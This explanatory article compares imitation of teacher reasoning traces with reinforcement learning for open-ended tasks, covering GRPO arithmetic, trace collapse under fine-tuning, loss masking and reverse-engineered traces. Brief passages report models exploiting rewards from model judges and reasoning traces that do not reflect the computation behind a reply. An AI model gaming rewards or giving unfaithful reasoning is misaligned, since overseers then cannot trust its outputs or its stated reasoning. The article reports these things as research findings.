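# Training models to reason on open-ended tasks by checking what the reasoning does, not by copying a teacher's traces

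## Two ways to teach a model to reason

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and a sampling procedure picks one. Many models now write a reasoning trace before the answer, working through the problem by restating it, trying an approach, correcting mistakes and settling on a plan. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model of that name, describes a common layout in which the trace appears between a pair of tags that mark it as thinking, followed by the answer for the user.

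An online shop uses a model to answer customer messages. A customer writes that she ordered a cot three weeks ago, that the tracking page has not changed since Monday, and that her baby is due on the 14th. She asks whether the parcel is lost. In its trace, the model writes a plan to say where the parcel is, acknowledge the due date, and offer an express replacement. It adds the rationale that a refund would do little for her, since she mentions the due date and needs a cot before then. It then writes the reply. The task is open-ended because many different replies would be good, and no single one is the correct reply.

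### Copying a trace, or rewarding one

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a developer obtains a trace and a reply from a stronger model or a human expert and trains the student model to reproduce them. Write $x$ for the customer's message, $z^\star$ for the teacher's trace and $y^\star$ for the teacher's reply, and string the last two together into one sequence of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$. In the notation of Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, the loss is then

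$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(z^\star, y^\star \mid x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(t_i \mid x, t_{<i}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the student, with weights $\theta$, assigns to a token. Lowering the loss means making the teacher's exact text more probable. The student writes nothing of its own during this training.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the student instead writes its own traces, and a check scores the result. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released models, introduced the method under that name. Earlier reinforcement learning for language models mostly used a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences. RLVR replaces this with a verification function, which gives a fixed reward for a correct answer (10 in *Tulu 3*) and 0 otherwise. For school mathematics, the function extracts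 the last number in the output and compares it with the known solution. The function does not check the trace, so training reinforces any trace that happens to end in a correct answer.

How the reward changes the model depends on the algorithm. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek report. For each prompt the model samples a group of $G$ outputs, each output gets a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm computes an advantage:

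$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose the model samples four traces with replies to the cot message, and some grader scores them 0.85, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.15. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the advantages are +1.4, +0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. Training makes the tokens of the first two samples more probable and those of the last two less probable, most strongly at the extremes. (Dividing by three instead of four inside the standard deviation gives ±1.21 and ±0.17. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on this convention, and puts a small floor under the deviation for groups in which all samples score alike.)

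The advantage is relative, so dividing all four scores by ten leaves it unchanged. Four poor replies with trivially different scores therefore produce an update as strong as four replies that differ widely in quality. This matters when a grader's scores vary randomly by a few hundredths, but hardly at all with a pass/fail test, where four failures get the same score and so have zero advantage.

*DeepSeekMath* also compares two kinds of reward. An outcome reward scores the finished output and gives every token in it the same advantage. In the best sample, the tokens of the plan, rationale and reply all get +1.4. With a process reward, a second model grades each step, and the algorithm normalises these grades across the whole group. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised grades from its own step onward, so a plan token's advantage includes the grades for the plan, rationale and reply,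 while a reply token's includes only the reply's grade.

### Where the scores come from

The formula works with any numbers as rewards. In mathematics the rewards come from comparing the model's answer with the correct one, and in programming they come from running the code. The method has worked very well in both. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with no imitation stage, using a reward that gave one point for accuracy and one for using the tags. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

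The cot reply can't be checked by matching it to a known answer or by running it. Counselling is harder still to check, because it may take weeks to find out whether a response helped, if anyone ever does. The obvious substitute is a model judge, a language model that scores replies against written criteria, but somebody has to design the criteria, and the judge's own abilities limit what it can reward. DeepSeek acknowledges in its report that dependable rewards are difficult to build for tasks such as writing, and that a model in training finds ways to exploit rewards assigned by another model. It therefore used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's last reinforcement learning stage. It also based the helpfulness reward on the final answer alone, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. That reward would therefore not detect a nonsensical plan or rationale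 about the due date.

The alternative to copying a teacher's traces starts from an idea in programming, that a program can be judged by what it does. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model that writes Python functions from short descriptions. The team counted a program as correct if it passed a set of unit tests, and wrote 164 problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They credit this standard, called functional correctness, to earlier work on code translation, including that of Kulal and colleagues (2019). The prevailing practice was to compare a program with a reference solution, often using BLEU, a score for overlapping word sequences, but a vast number of different programs can do the same job. When the team computed BLEU for Codex's programs, the scores overlapped so heavily that incorrect programs often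 scored higher than correct ones.

A developer can judge a reasoning trace the same way, by what it does rather than how closely it resembles a teacher's. These functional checks test whether the reply carries out the plan in the trace, whether the customer's message supports the reasons given, and whether the trace makes the reply better. None of them requires a correct reply for comparison.

A plan-following check is only partly like a unit test. A unit test runs the program, and passing it is close to what the user wanted. A plan-following check compares the model's reply with the model's own plan, usually with a model as the judge, and the customer does not care about the plan. If the plan is to send her an irrelevant discount code for garden furniture, a reply that follows it exactly is still a bad reply. Checks on the trace can add to a judgement of the reply but cannot replace it.

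### The case against copying

Why bother, if a stronger model can supply good traces to copy? One complaint concerns the loss itself. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, write out its gradient. At a position where the teacher wrote token $g$, the derivative with respect to the student's raw score for a token $v$ is

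$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_v} = p_v - \mathbb{I}[v = g],$$

with $p_v$ the probability that the student gave to $v$, and the last term 1 for the teacher's token and 0 for all others. Say the teacher wrote "sorry" where the student gives "sorry" 0.3 and "apologies" 0.5. The update pushes "sorry" up with strength 0.7 and "apologies" down with strength 0.5. Now say the teacher wrote "14th" where the student gives "14th" 0.3 and "15th" 0.5. The update is identical, though one slip is a matter of taste and the other gets the due date wrong.

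Ruan and colleagues tested how much this hurts accuracy. They took school mathematics problems that a model had solved correctly, replaced one token of the solution at a time with the model's second and third choices, and let the model finish from there. If every replacement led to a wrong answer, they called the token critical. In their illustration, swapping "calculate" for "determine" was harmless, but swapping "consider" for "break" led to a wrong answer. Training on the critical tokens alone, fewer than 12% of the total, beat ordinary SFT on the average of eleven mathematics benchmarks for all five models they tried. Gains ranged from half a point (LLaMA3.1-8B, 38.7 to 39.2) to more than six points (Qwen2.5-7B, 52.8 to 59.2).

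That is decent evidence that plain SFT wastes effort on wording, but weaker evidence against imitation, because the solutions were the model's own, not a teacher's. The test for a critical token also needs an answer key, so nobody can run it on the cot reply. *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) describes a test that needs no key. It pairs outputs with the wrong inputs, fine-tunes a copy of the model on the scrambled pairs, and checks which tokens the copy now predicts better. The copy would get better at predicting "Thank you for getting in touch", which fits any customer, but not "before the 14th". Both methods still imitate the examples but weight their tokens better. An outcome reward also gives every token in a sample the same advantage, so "sorry" in the best sample gets the same +1.4 as the date. Reinforcement learning avoids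 this problem only because "sorry" also appears in bad samples, so the updates to that word's probability roughly cancel over many groups.

A further complaint is that the teacher's trace is one good trace among many. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, make this precise. For a prompt $p$, let $s(p)$ be the share of all valid traces, weighted by probability, that the SFT data reveal. The full distribution of valid traces and one cut down to the revealed part then produce exactly the same training data, even though they differ by

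$$2\,\mathbb{E}[1 - s(p)],$$

on a scale where 2 means no overlap at all. If the shop's single teacher trace represents 2% of the good ways to think about the cot message, the gap for that prompt is 1.96. From that trace alone the student cannot tell whether opening with the parcel's location was essential or just the teacher's habit.

On an open-ended task $s(p)$ must be tiny, so this objection is stronger there than in arithmetic. But it concerns what the data alone can establish, and a pre-trained student also draws on a lot of other knowledge. Kong and colleagues also see a use for copying. In their account, SFT supplies the component skills, and reinforcement learning separates and recombines them, but only where the model already produces the useful step occasionally and the reward favours it. In their experiments, which used synthetic string-manipulation tasks, results on unfamiliar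 problems were best when SFT covered every basic skill and reinforcement learning concentrated on new combinations.

The remaining complaint, and the oldest, is that during SFT the student always predicts the next token of a text the teacher has written so far, but in use it continues its own. If the student's trace begins by misreading the cot message as a demand for a refund, it has to continue from an error the teacher never made, and training hasn't shown it how to recover. This mismatch is called exposure bias, and *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) traces work on it back to imitation learning in 2011. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, measured it in a small student of two large teachers. The student's next-token predictions on its own text diverged from its predictions on the teacher's text, and the gap grew as the trace got longer.

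The standard remedy is on-policy distillation, in which the student writes and the teacher grades each token. This removes the mismatch for the student, but the teacher now has to judge text unlike its own. Wang and colleagues found that the teacher mostly just penalized the student's tokens, which gives the student little information about what to write instead. Their method lets the student write until it strays too far, then goes back to the last sound step and has the teacher continue from there, for an average gain of about 3%. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) instead trains the teacher, before distillation, to recover from beginnings that the student wrote. Exposure bias is therefore a reason not to copy fixed texts, but it isn't a reason to avoid learning from a teacher.

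There is also evidence in favor of imitation. DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's outputs and reports that they reason strongly, better than the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models. But DeepSeek also argues that imitation can hold a model back, because human-written solutions tend to leave out reflection and checking. Its results are mixed. R1-Zero, which was trained without copied traces, scored 77.9% on AIME but only 24.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of user preference. An early checkpoint of R1, whose training included a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning, scored 59.0% on AIME and 50.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Copying went with worse results where a verifier existed and better results where it did not, so the case against imitation in mathematics may not carry over to writing. This is only one comparison, though, and DeepSeek attributes the drop in mathematics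 to the small size of the data set. Fine-tuning can also cause format collapse, in which traces are empty or answers are missing, but that is a separate matter from the quality of the reasoning.

### Grounded, followed, faithful

Suppose the shop decides to check the traces. It could be checking for any of three things, which are easy to run together. A trace is grounded if the material the model was given supports its claims. It is followed if the reply does what the plan set out. It is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the reply. (Some papers write "faithful" for what is here called grounded.) Each can fail while the other two hold:

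| What happens with the cot message | Grounded | Followed | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trace notes that the customer has phoned twice, which she never said, and plans an apology for the missed calls. The reply apologises for them because of that note. | no | yes | yes |
| The trace cites the due date, and the model offers express delivery for that reason. The reply leaves out the parcel's location, which the plan had promised. | yes | no | yes |
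| The trace cites the due date and plans an express replacement. The reply offers one, but the model offers one to every customer, whatever the trace contains. | yes | yes | no |

A person or a competent model judge can catch the first two failures by reading the message, the trace and the reply, but can't catch the last from a single exchange, because a trace with that failure looks just like one that worked.

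A model can learn to copy another model's reasoning text without learning the computation that accompanied it. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, solves some arithmetic problems with the help of filler, such as counting to 100 or a row of dots, while the useful computation happens in its internal activations. The researchers then fine-tuned another model, Qwen3-235B, to copy the filler. It learned to produce the filler but did not benefit from it, since its accuracy rose by as much without the filler as with it. Filler is an extreme case, because a plan for a reply has content that a model could use. To find out whether the model does use it, an experimenter has to intervene, for instance by swapping in a different plan and checking whether the reply to the customer changes.

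## Fine-tuned models that lose the structure of their reasoning

A functional check needs a reasoning trace, and fine-tuning can stop a model from writing one. Suppose the shop takes a model that reasons before it answers and fine-tunes it on 3,000 old customer messages, each paired with the reply staff sent. The data contain no traces because the staff never wrote down their reasoning. After training, the model's replies may sound more like the shop's, but it may also answer the cot message with nothing between the thinking tags. The shop then can't compare a plan with the reply or stated reasons with the message.

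Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, measured how often fine-tuned models lose the structure of their reasoning. They sorted every output by the state of its reasoning trace. A valid trace is complete and non-empty, and a program can separate it from the answer. An empty trace has tags with nothing between them. A trace is missing if the program finds none, and truncated if it starts but never properly ends. They reported the share of outputs in each category, the overall accuracy, and the accuracy among outputs with valid traces.

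Comparing the two accuracies helps distinguish a model that reasons badly from one that has stopped reasoning. If accuracy among valid traces stays steady while the share of valid traces falls, the remaining reasoning still works, but the model reasons less often. The categories don't measure quality, so a valid trace can still be ungrounded or unfaithful, or contain a plan that the reply doesn't follow.

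### Training on answers without traces

The cause in this study is fine-tuning on data without traces, not copying a teacher's traces. Twist and colleagues trained four open models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on 2,674 chemistry questions. The models already wrote traces, but each training answer consisted of an explanation and a final answer, with no separate trace. The team trained for three passes over the data using LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Every 100 steps, they tested the models on 256 questions from each of chemistry, GSM8K (school mathematics) and EvalPlus (Python programming).

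A developer with such data still has to decide whether to insert an empty pair of thinking tags before each answer, where the trace would go, or leave the tags out. Twist and colleagues tried both on every model.

Qwen3-8B stopped reasoning about chemistry whether the tags were empty or left out. Before training, it wrote valid traces for 73% of the chemistry questions. With empty tags, its usual convention, that share fell to about 10% after 400 steps and to zero by step 700 of 2,000. Its accuracy rose from 29% to 54%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have called the training a success. Nemotron-7B behaved the same way. Llama-R1-8B lost nearly all its valid traces when the tags were left out, but with empty tags it still wrote them for 71% of questions. Olmo-3-7B's share of valid traces fell from 84% to about 60% under both formats, mostly because of truncation, and its chemistry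 accuracy did not improve.

The damage also spread to mathematics, which was not in the training data. Before training, Qwen3-8B wrote valid traces for 98% of the GSM8K problems. This fell to 60% after training with empty tags and 96% after training without tags. Olmo and Llama showed the opposite pattern. Olmo wrote valid traces for 80% of the problems after training with empty tags and 45% after training without tags, and Llama for 100% and 59%. All three models did worse when trained in their own default format. Nemotron kept its traces in mathematics under both formats, and programming suffered less overall.

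The gradient in the previous section explains why empty tags can do so much harm. Right after the opening tag, the target token is the closing tag. If the student gives the closing tag a probability of 0.01 there, the update pushes it up with strength 0.99, and all 2,674 examples push in the same direction. The answers vary in wording, but every example trains the student to skip the reasoning, as would an archive of customer-service replies.

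In single runs, a larger model, Qwen3-14B, also lost its chemistry traces, and Qwen3-8B lost traces when trained on mathematics or code instead of chemistry. The loss tended to be worst in the subject of the training data. A lower learning rate delayed the loss, but the model also learned less chemistry.

### What the lost traces were worth

Losing the trace may not have hurt the chemistry answers. Before training, Qwen3-8B got 40% of the questions right when it wrote a valid trace. After training, it got 54% right with no trace. The reasoning may have moved into the reply, where the structural measures don't count it. The training answers open with an explanation, so a model that imitates them can work through the question there. A developer who only wants correct chemistry might be content with that, but one who wants to check a plan against the reply can't, because the model no longer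 writes a plan.

In mathematics, accuracy did fall. Qwen3-8B trained with empty tags dropped from 95.3% to 79.5% on GSM8K, while its accuracy among valid traces stayed at 98.4%. Twist and colleagues read this as a model that reasons as well as ever but less often. Their figures allow a closer look. After training, 60.2% of the outputs had valid traces, 21.7% had empty ones and 18.2% had truncated ones. The valid traces contribute

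$$0.602 \times 98.4 \approx 59.2$$

percentage points of the overall 79.5. A truncated output never reaches a usable answer, so the other 20.3 points must come from outputs with empty traces, and about 94% of those must have been right. Skipping the trace therefore cost little. Nearly all the lost accuracy came from traces that the model started and did not finish. (The model may have skipped its trace mainly on easy problems, so this does not show that traces are useless in arithmetic.)

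*OraclePhys* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to distinguish the loss of a trace from the loss of an ability. It trained Qwen3-8B to read a description of a steel frame and rank its storeys by how far each one deforms sideways under a load. The training used correct rankings from a physics solver and no traces. On frames taller than any in the training data, the model's accuracy at picking the most deformed storey rose from 25% to 86%.

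This training disabled the model's thinking mode, and turning the tags back on is not a reliable fix. When Li and colleagues restored thinking mode, accuracy on unseen frames fell, and explicit reasoning brought no benefit in three comparisons planned in advance. The most likely explanation is that the model had learned to go directly from the description to the ranking, so producing a trace first put it in a situation it had not been trained for.

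Both results come from tasks with a correct answer. They don't settle whether a plan improves the reply to the cot message.

### Leaving the empty trace out of the loss

The remedy that Twist and colleagues tested is loss masking. The training text still contains the empty tags, but the loss ignores them. In the notation of the SFT loss, each token gets a weight $m_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \log \pi_\theta(t_i \mid x, t_{<i}),$$

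with $m_i = 0$ for the tokens of the empty trace and $m_i = 1$ for those of the answer. The push towards an immediate closing tag disappears. The model still sees the empty tags as context while it learns the answer, but training no longer rewards it for producing them. A variant called response-only training removes the user's question from the loss as well, while the basic version leaves the question in.

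The team compared masking with distillation, in which a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, supplied traces for the chemistry data. The table shows the percentage of chemistry questions with a valid trace at the end of training, and accuracy in brackets. Ordinary fine-tuning uses each model's default way of handling missing traces.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Trace masked | Response only | Teacher traces |
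|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73 (29) | 0 (54) | 81 (43) | 83 (45) | 99 (51) |
| Nemotron-7B | 73 (34) | 0 (54) | 75 (44) | 82 (50) | 98 (45) |
| Llama-R1-8B | 57 (32) | 0 (55) | 62 (42) | 54 (39) | 98 (55) |
| Olmo-3-7B | 84 (24) | 59 (20) | 62 (21) | 71 (32) | 24 (11) |

Masking kept most of the first three models' traces valid, including at least 99% of each model's traces in mathematics. But with masking, Qwen and Llama learned less chemistry than they did with ordinary fine-tuning. Most of these figures have an uncertainty of about seven percentage points, so Nemotron's 50% and 54% are not clearly different.

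Llama's results also show that developers can learn little from a count of valid traces. With its trace masked, Llama kept the structure of its reasoning, writing a valid trace for every GSM8K problem, but its accuracy fell from 86% to 72%. The reasoning in Qwen's remaining valid traces seems to have declined less. GPT-5-mini, acting as judge, rated 94 of 100 valid GSM8K traces correct before ordinary fine-tuning and 92 of 100 after it.

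### When the teacher's traces are the problem

Training on teacher traces gave Qwen and Llama the best combination of valid traces and accuracy in the table. For Nemotron, it preserved the format but had no clear advantage in accuracy. For Olmo, the share of valid traces on GSM8K fell from almost 100% to 22%, and accuracy fell from 97% to 21%. The few traces Olmo completed were still nearly always right.

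In one run, 79% of Olmo's GSM8K outputs had truncated traces, and none of these outputs had reached the length limit. The model stopped generating before it closed the trace, although every teacher trace in the training data had a closing tag. Twist and colleagues suggest that Olmo's earlier reinforcement learning may have interacted badly with the new fine-tuning, but they did not test this.

This is direct evidence that training on teacher traces can break a model's format. It is weaker evidence against copying a teacher's reasoning, because GPT-5-mini never solved the problems. The team gave it each question and the correct answer and asked for a concise summary of the steps, so the student learned from short explanations written with the answer already known. GPT-5-mini also failed to produce a usable trace for 266 of the 2,674 examples. The team kept those examples without a trace, so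 about a tenth of the "teacher trace" data still taught the model to skip its reasoning.

The same data worked well for other models, so these flaws can't be the whole explanation. Imitation can teach a model the trace format as well as break it, since Llama-R1-8B learned to write traces mainly by training on text generated by DeepSeek-R1.

#### Traces cut short

Damage to the traces can undo the benefit of copying. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter student to do tasks on websites, such as finding an order in a shop's administration panel. The teacher, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, supplied 2,322 successful attempts, with a written trace before each action. They also trained copies of the student on the same attempts with the traces shortened or removed, and tested them on 381 tasks from the WebArena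 benchmark.

| Training data | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None (the student before training) | 31.0% |
| Full traces | 41.5% |
| No traces | 33.6% |
| Traces cut to 500 characters | 31.0% |
| Traces cut to 250 characters | 26.8% |

The traces averaged about 1,000 characters, so the milder cut removed roughly half of a typical trace. It also erased the entire gain from training. The harsher cut left the student worse than before training. Lù and Reddy suggest that the student learned to write thoughts that break off in the middle, and that this is worse than acting without written thoughts. This is plausible, but they measured completed tasks and did not count broken traces. The difference between 33.6% and 31.0% is only about ten tasks. The drop to 26.8% is harder to attribute to chance.

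The comparison at the top of the table matters more to a developer deciding whether to copy traces. Models trained on intact teacher traces scored almost eight points higher than models trained on the same actions without traces. The experiment supports copying traces whole rather than processing them carelessly, such as by cutting every example to a fixed length to save memory.

Giving the teacher a larger thinking budget did not make its traces better training data. When Lù and Reddy tried this with Gemini, the visible traces did not get longer, and a student trained on them completed only 24.4% of the tasks. They suspect that Gemini did more of its reasoning in hidden form and that the visible traces summarized it. If they are right, a student can't recover the omitted reasoning from the traces.

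#### Solutions that skip steps

Human experts leave out steps too. A mathematician who writes "solving the quadratic, we obtain" expects the reader to do the algebra. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, tested what happens when a model copies such solutions. They collected 417 past AIME problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed to solve in 32 attempts, and fine-tuned the model on human solutions to them. Afterwards it did very well on those 417 problems. But because it had learned to jump to the next result without learning how to get there, it did worse on new problems than it had before fine-tuning. This comparison uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right.

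Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL) addresses this problem by rewriting the expert's solution in the student's own words before training on it. A second copy of the student, given the expert's solution, acts as the teacher. For reasoning models, the student proposes each token of a new, more detailed solution. DAIL keeps the token if the teacher gives it a high enough probability and otherwise replaces it with one from the teacher. The new solution follows the expert's approach in text that the student might have generated.

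Knowing the answer has a drawback, because the teacher can force a derivation towards a result it has already seen. DAIL therefore uses another copy of the model as a bad example. This copy sees only the expert's intermediate results, with the steps between them removed, which makes it inclined to jump from one to the next. The training loss for a rewritten solution $r$ is

$$\sum_{t} \Big[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}\big) - \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{jump}}\big) \Big],$$

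where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of next-token probabilities are at position $t$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the second term. Lowering the loss moves the student towards the teacher and away from the copy that jumps. Mendes and colleagues report gains of up to 31% in pass@128, and this loss worked better than ordinary SFT on the same rewritten solutions.

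They also trained reasoning models on 669 olympiad proofs, which have no final answer for a program to match. Those models reached about the same performance as before with half the tokens. The shop could take a similar approach to terse reasoning from experts. An experienced agent's note on the cot message might read "due 14th, send express", leaving out the check that express delivery would arrive in time. A model that had seen the note could write out that check before the student trained on the note.

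#### How far this supports the warning about copying

The experiments above only partly support a common warning from advocates of rewarding reasoning, that copying a teacher's traces makes models lose their format on open-ended tasks. Lù and Reddy's student models lost skill after training on damaged traces, and Mendes and colleagues' student model lost accuracy on new problems after copying solutions that skipped steps, but neither team measured format collapse. Twist and colleagues did measure it, and found it in one of four models after training on teacher traces that were really summaries.

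All three teams also tested their models on tasks with a definite result. The idea that copying good, complete traces would break the format of a counselling model or a story writer is therefore an inference from chemistry questions and one badly affected model. This could be right, since a student trained on counselling traces might also stop before closing them. But the best-supported cause of format collapse is training on replies with no traces at all, and a developer can avoid much of that by masking a few tokens. Imitation can also fail in a way no structural measure would detect, if the student puts every tag in place and writes a good plan, but then writes a reply that doesn't follow it.

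### Reinforcement learning can fail as well

Rewarding a lost format with GRPO can restore it only if the model still produces the format some of the time. Suppose the shop's grader gives −1 to any output without a complete trace, and otherwise scores the quality of the reply between 0 and 1. If all four of the model's samples for the cot message lack a trace, all four rewards are −1. Every advantage is then zero, so the reward doesn't change the model. A penalty of −100 would have the same result, because all four samples would still have equal rewards.

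The paper on CIGPO, a training method, reports this failure in its GRPO baseline. Every sample earned the same minimum format penalty, so the advantage was zero and training could not recover.

One good sample would be enough to change this. If one of the four outputs has a complete trace and its reply scores 0.5, the mean is −0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.65. The good sample gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, which strongly pushes the model back towards writing traces. But that one sample can be hard to get. If the model writes a valid trace 10% of the time, a group of 16 samples has about an 81% chance of containing at least one. At 0.2%, Llama-R1-8B's final rate on chemistry, the chance falls to about 3%. Twist and colleagues always took the most likely next token, so random sampling might produce traces somewhat more often. A grader that gave partial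 credit, for example for opening a trace without closing it, could make the samples' scores differ. So could a little SFT on well-formed outputs before reinforcement learning.

The same arithmetic applies to the content of an answer. Li and colleagues sampled 50 rankings for each of their harder steel frames, and for 6% of the frames, all 50 were wrong. GRPO can't learn from those frames if all the wrong answers to a frame get the same score. Mendes and colleagues ran GRPO on their 417 hard problems, where correct samples were very rare. The model learned from its few lucky successes and improved on the training problems, but did worse on new ones.

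Reinforcement learning can also break outputs that were fine before training. Li and colleagues compared SFT with GRPO from the same starting model, with the same prompts and number of steps. The starting model found the most deformed storey in 66% of the harder frames. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, both methods raised this to 76%. At $10^{-4}$, SFT ended at 69%, while GRPO fell to 49% and the model produced outputs that ran on far too long. These were single runs, without the safeguards practitioners would normally add at such a high rate, such as a length penalty. Even so, they suggest that a failure blamed on SFT may come from the training settings.

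A fine-tuned model can keep its reasoning tags while the reasoning between them shrinks. If a reply scores as well after a one-line trace as after a full plan, an outcome reward doesn't favour the plan, so training can shorten it. In one study of subjective tasks, outcome rewards shrank the reasoning towards nothing. A format reward would do little to prevent this, because a single word between the tags counts as a valid trace.

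## DeepWriter and other systems that learn reasoning from finished answers

The shop's archive holds 3,000 staff replies and no reasoning traces. Fine-tuning on the replies directly could stop the model from reasoning, but the shop can also use them to test traces. If a plan for the cot message is good, a model that has read it should give a higher probability to the reply an experienced staff member wrote. Computing that probability doesn't require a teacher's trace, an answer key or a model judge.

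### Searching for a trace that fits a known text

Wang, Que and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, start from a finished text and search for a trace that could have led to it. They then fine-tune a model on the traces they find. They call the method REER and the resulting model DeepWriter-8B.

The search scores a trace $z$ by the perplexity of the finished text $y$. For a text of $T$ tokens written in response to a prompt $x$, this is

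$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x, z) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, z, y_{<i})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty. A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

The phrase "new cot by express" from the staff reply can serve as an example, with each word treated as one token. Without a trace, the model might give the first three words a probability of 0.9 each and "express" only 0.1, for a perplexity of 1.92. After a trace that connects the due date to fast delivery, the probabilities might be 0.88 for each of the first three words and 0.3 for "express", which lowers the perplexity to 1.49. After a trace that contains only a plan to be polite and clear, they might be 0.98 and 0.06, which raises the perplexity to 2.05. The search would therefore choose the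 trace about the due date.

Nobody can try every possible trace, so the search improves a single one piece by piece:

1. A generator model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, reads the prompt and the finished text and writes a first trace, as if it were thinking aloud before writing.
2. The search selects one segment of the trace. The generator reads the prompt, the finished text and the rest of the trace, and proposes more detailed versions of that segment.
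3. The search puts each version into the trace and computes the perplexity of the finished text. It keeps the version with the lowest perplexity, or the original segment if no version beats it, so the perplexity never rises.
4. It moves on to other segments until the perplexity reaches a target or the search reaches its limit on iterations.

The texts came from Reddit's r/WritingPrompts forum, out-of-copyright books on Project Gutenberg, and existing data sets. Upvotes served as a rough measure of quality for the Reddit texts. For the books, GPT-4o wrote a prompt to match each opening. The search produced about 20,000 traces for 16,000 prompts in 25 categories. Wang and colleagues mixed these with public reasoning traces on mathematics, code and science to make 37,000 examples, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on them for three passes.

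During training, models began to repeat themselves in their thinking, so the team removed traces with many repeated phrases. They also removed traces that still contained deliberation in their last tenth, because a student trained on them might never learn to stop thinking and start writing.

#### Is this still copying a teacher?

The final step is plain SFT. DeepWriter learns to reproduce, token by token, traces it did not write, so the complaints about wording, about one trace among many and about exposure bias all apply. The generator is four times the student's size, so these are teacher traces by any ordinary definition. The other 17,000 or so examples were distilled traces from public data, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that DeepWriter acquired its reasoning "from scratch".

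In ordinary distillation, the teacher writes both the trace and the answer, so the student learns from answers no better than the teacher's own. In REER, a novelist or a popular Reddit writer can supply the answer, and the teacher only has to explain it. Some of the texts did come from models, since one of the data sets, WildChat, consists of conversations with ChatGPT. REER also tests the teacher's reasoning, keeping a revised segment only if it makes the finished text more probable.

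#### What the search contributed

The table gives scores on three writing benchmarks. LongBench-Write tests the writing of very long texts. The two HelloBench columns cover open questions and creative continuations, and the WritingBench column gives the mean score across six professional and creative fields. The last two rows are versions of DeepWriter, one trained on the unimproved first traces and one trained on the public reasoning data alone.

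| Model | LongBench-Write | HelloBench, questions | HelloBench, creative | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 97.8 | 83.9 | 93.2 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o | 83.1 | 83.7 | 87.6 | 75.7 |
| Claude 3.5 | 89.3 | 82.9 | 88.3 | 60.4 |
| LongWriter-8B | 76.5 | 80.1 | 82.6 | 53.0 |
| DeepWriter-8B | 91.3 | 82.6 | 87.5 | 71.8 |
| First traces only | 83.2 | 81.1 | 84.5 | 68.0 |
| No writing data | 82.9 | 70.9 | 73.7 | 62.7 |

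DeepWriter comes close to GPT-4o on most of these, which is impressive for a model with eight billion parameters. But model judges gave all the scores, and two of those judges were also among the models tested. Claude 3.7 graded LongBench-Write and WritingBench, where it came first, and GPT-4o graded HelloBench.

Wang and colleagues emphasize that DeepWriter scores more than 18 points higher than LongWriter-8B, an earlier open model, on WritingBench. But LongWriter is built on a different, older base model. DeepWriter's base model, trained only on mathematics, code and science traces, already scored 62.7, so about half of the lead existed before any training on writing data.

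The comparison with the first traces is the cleanest, because the prompts and texts stay the same and only the traces change. Choosing traces by their effect on the text produced better training data. The search added 8 points on LongBench-Write, nearly 4 on WritingBench, 3 on creative continuations and 1.6 on open questions.

The "no writing data" row is harder to interpret because that model had seen neither the traces nor the 16,000 prompts with their finished texts. Its lower scores may reflect the missing texts as much as the missing traces. The experiments also don't include a model trained on a strong teacher's traces for the same prompts, so they don't establish that reverse-engineered traces are better than ordinary teacher traces. DeepWriter is still good evidence that imitation can produce a capable writer that reasons before it writes, and it is the best reply to the case against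 imitation on open-ended tasks.

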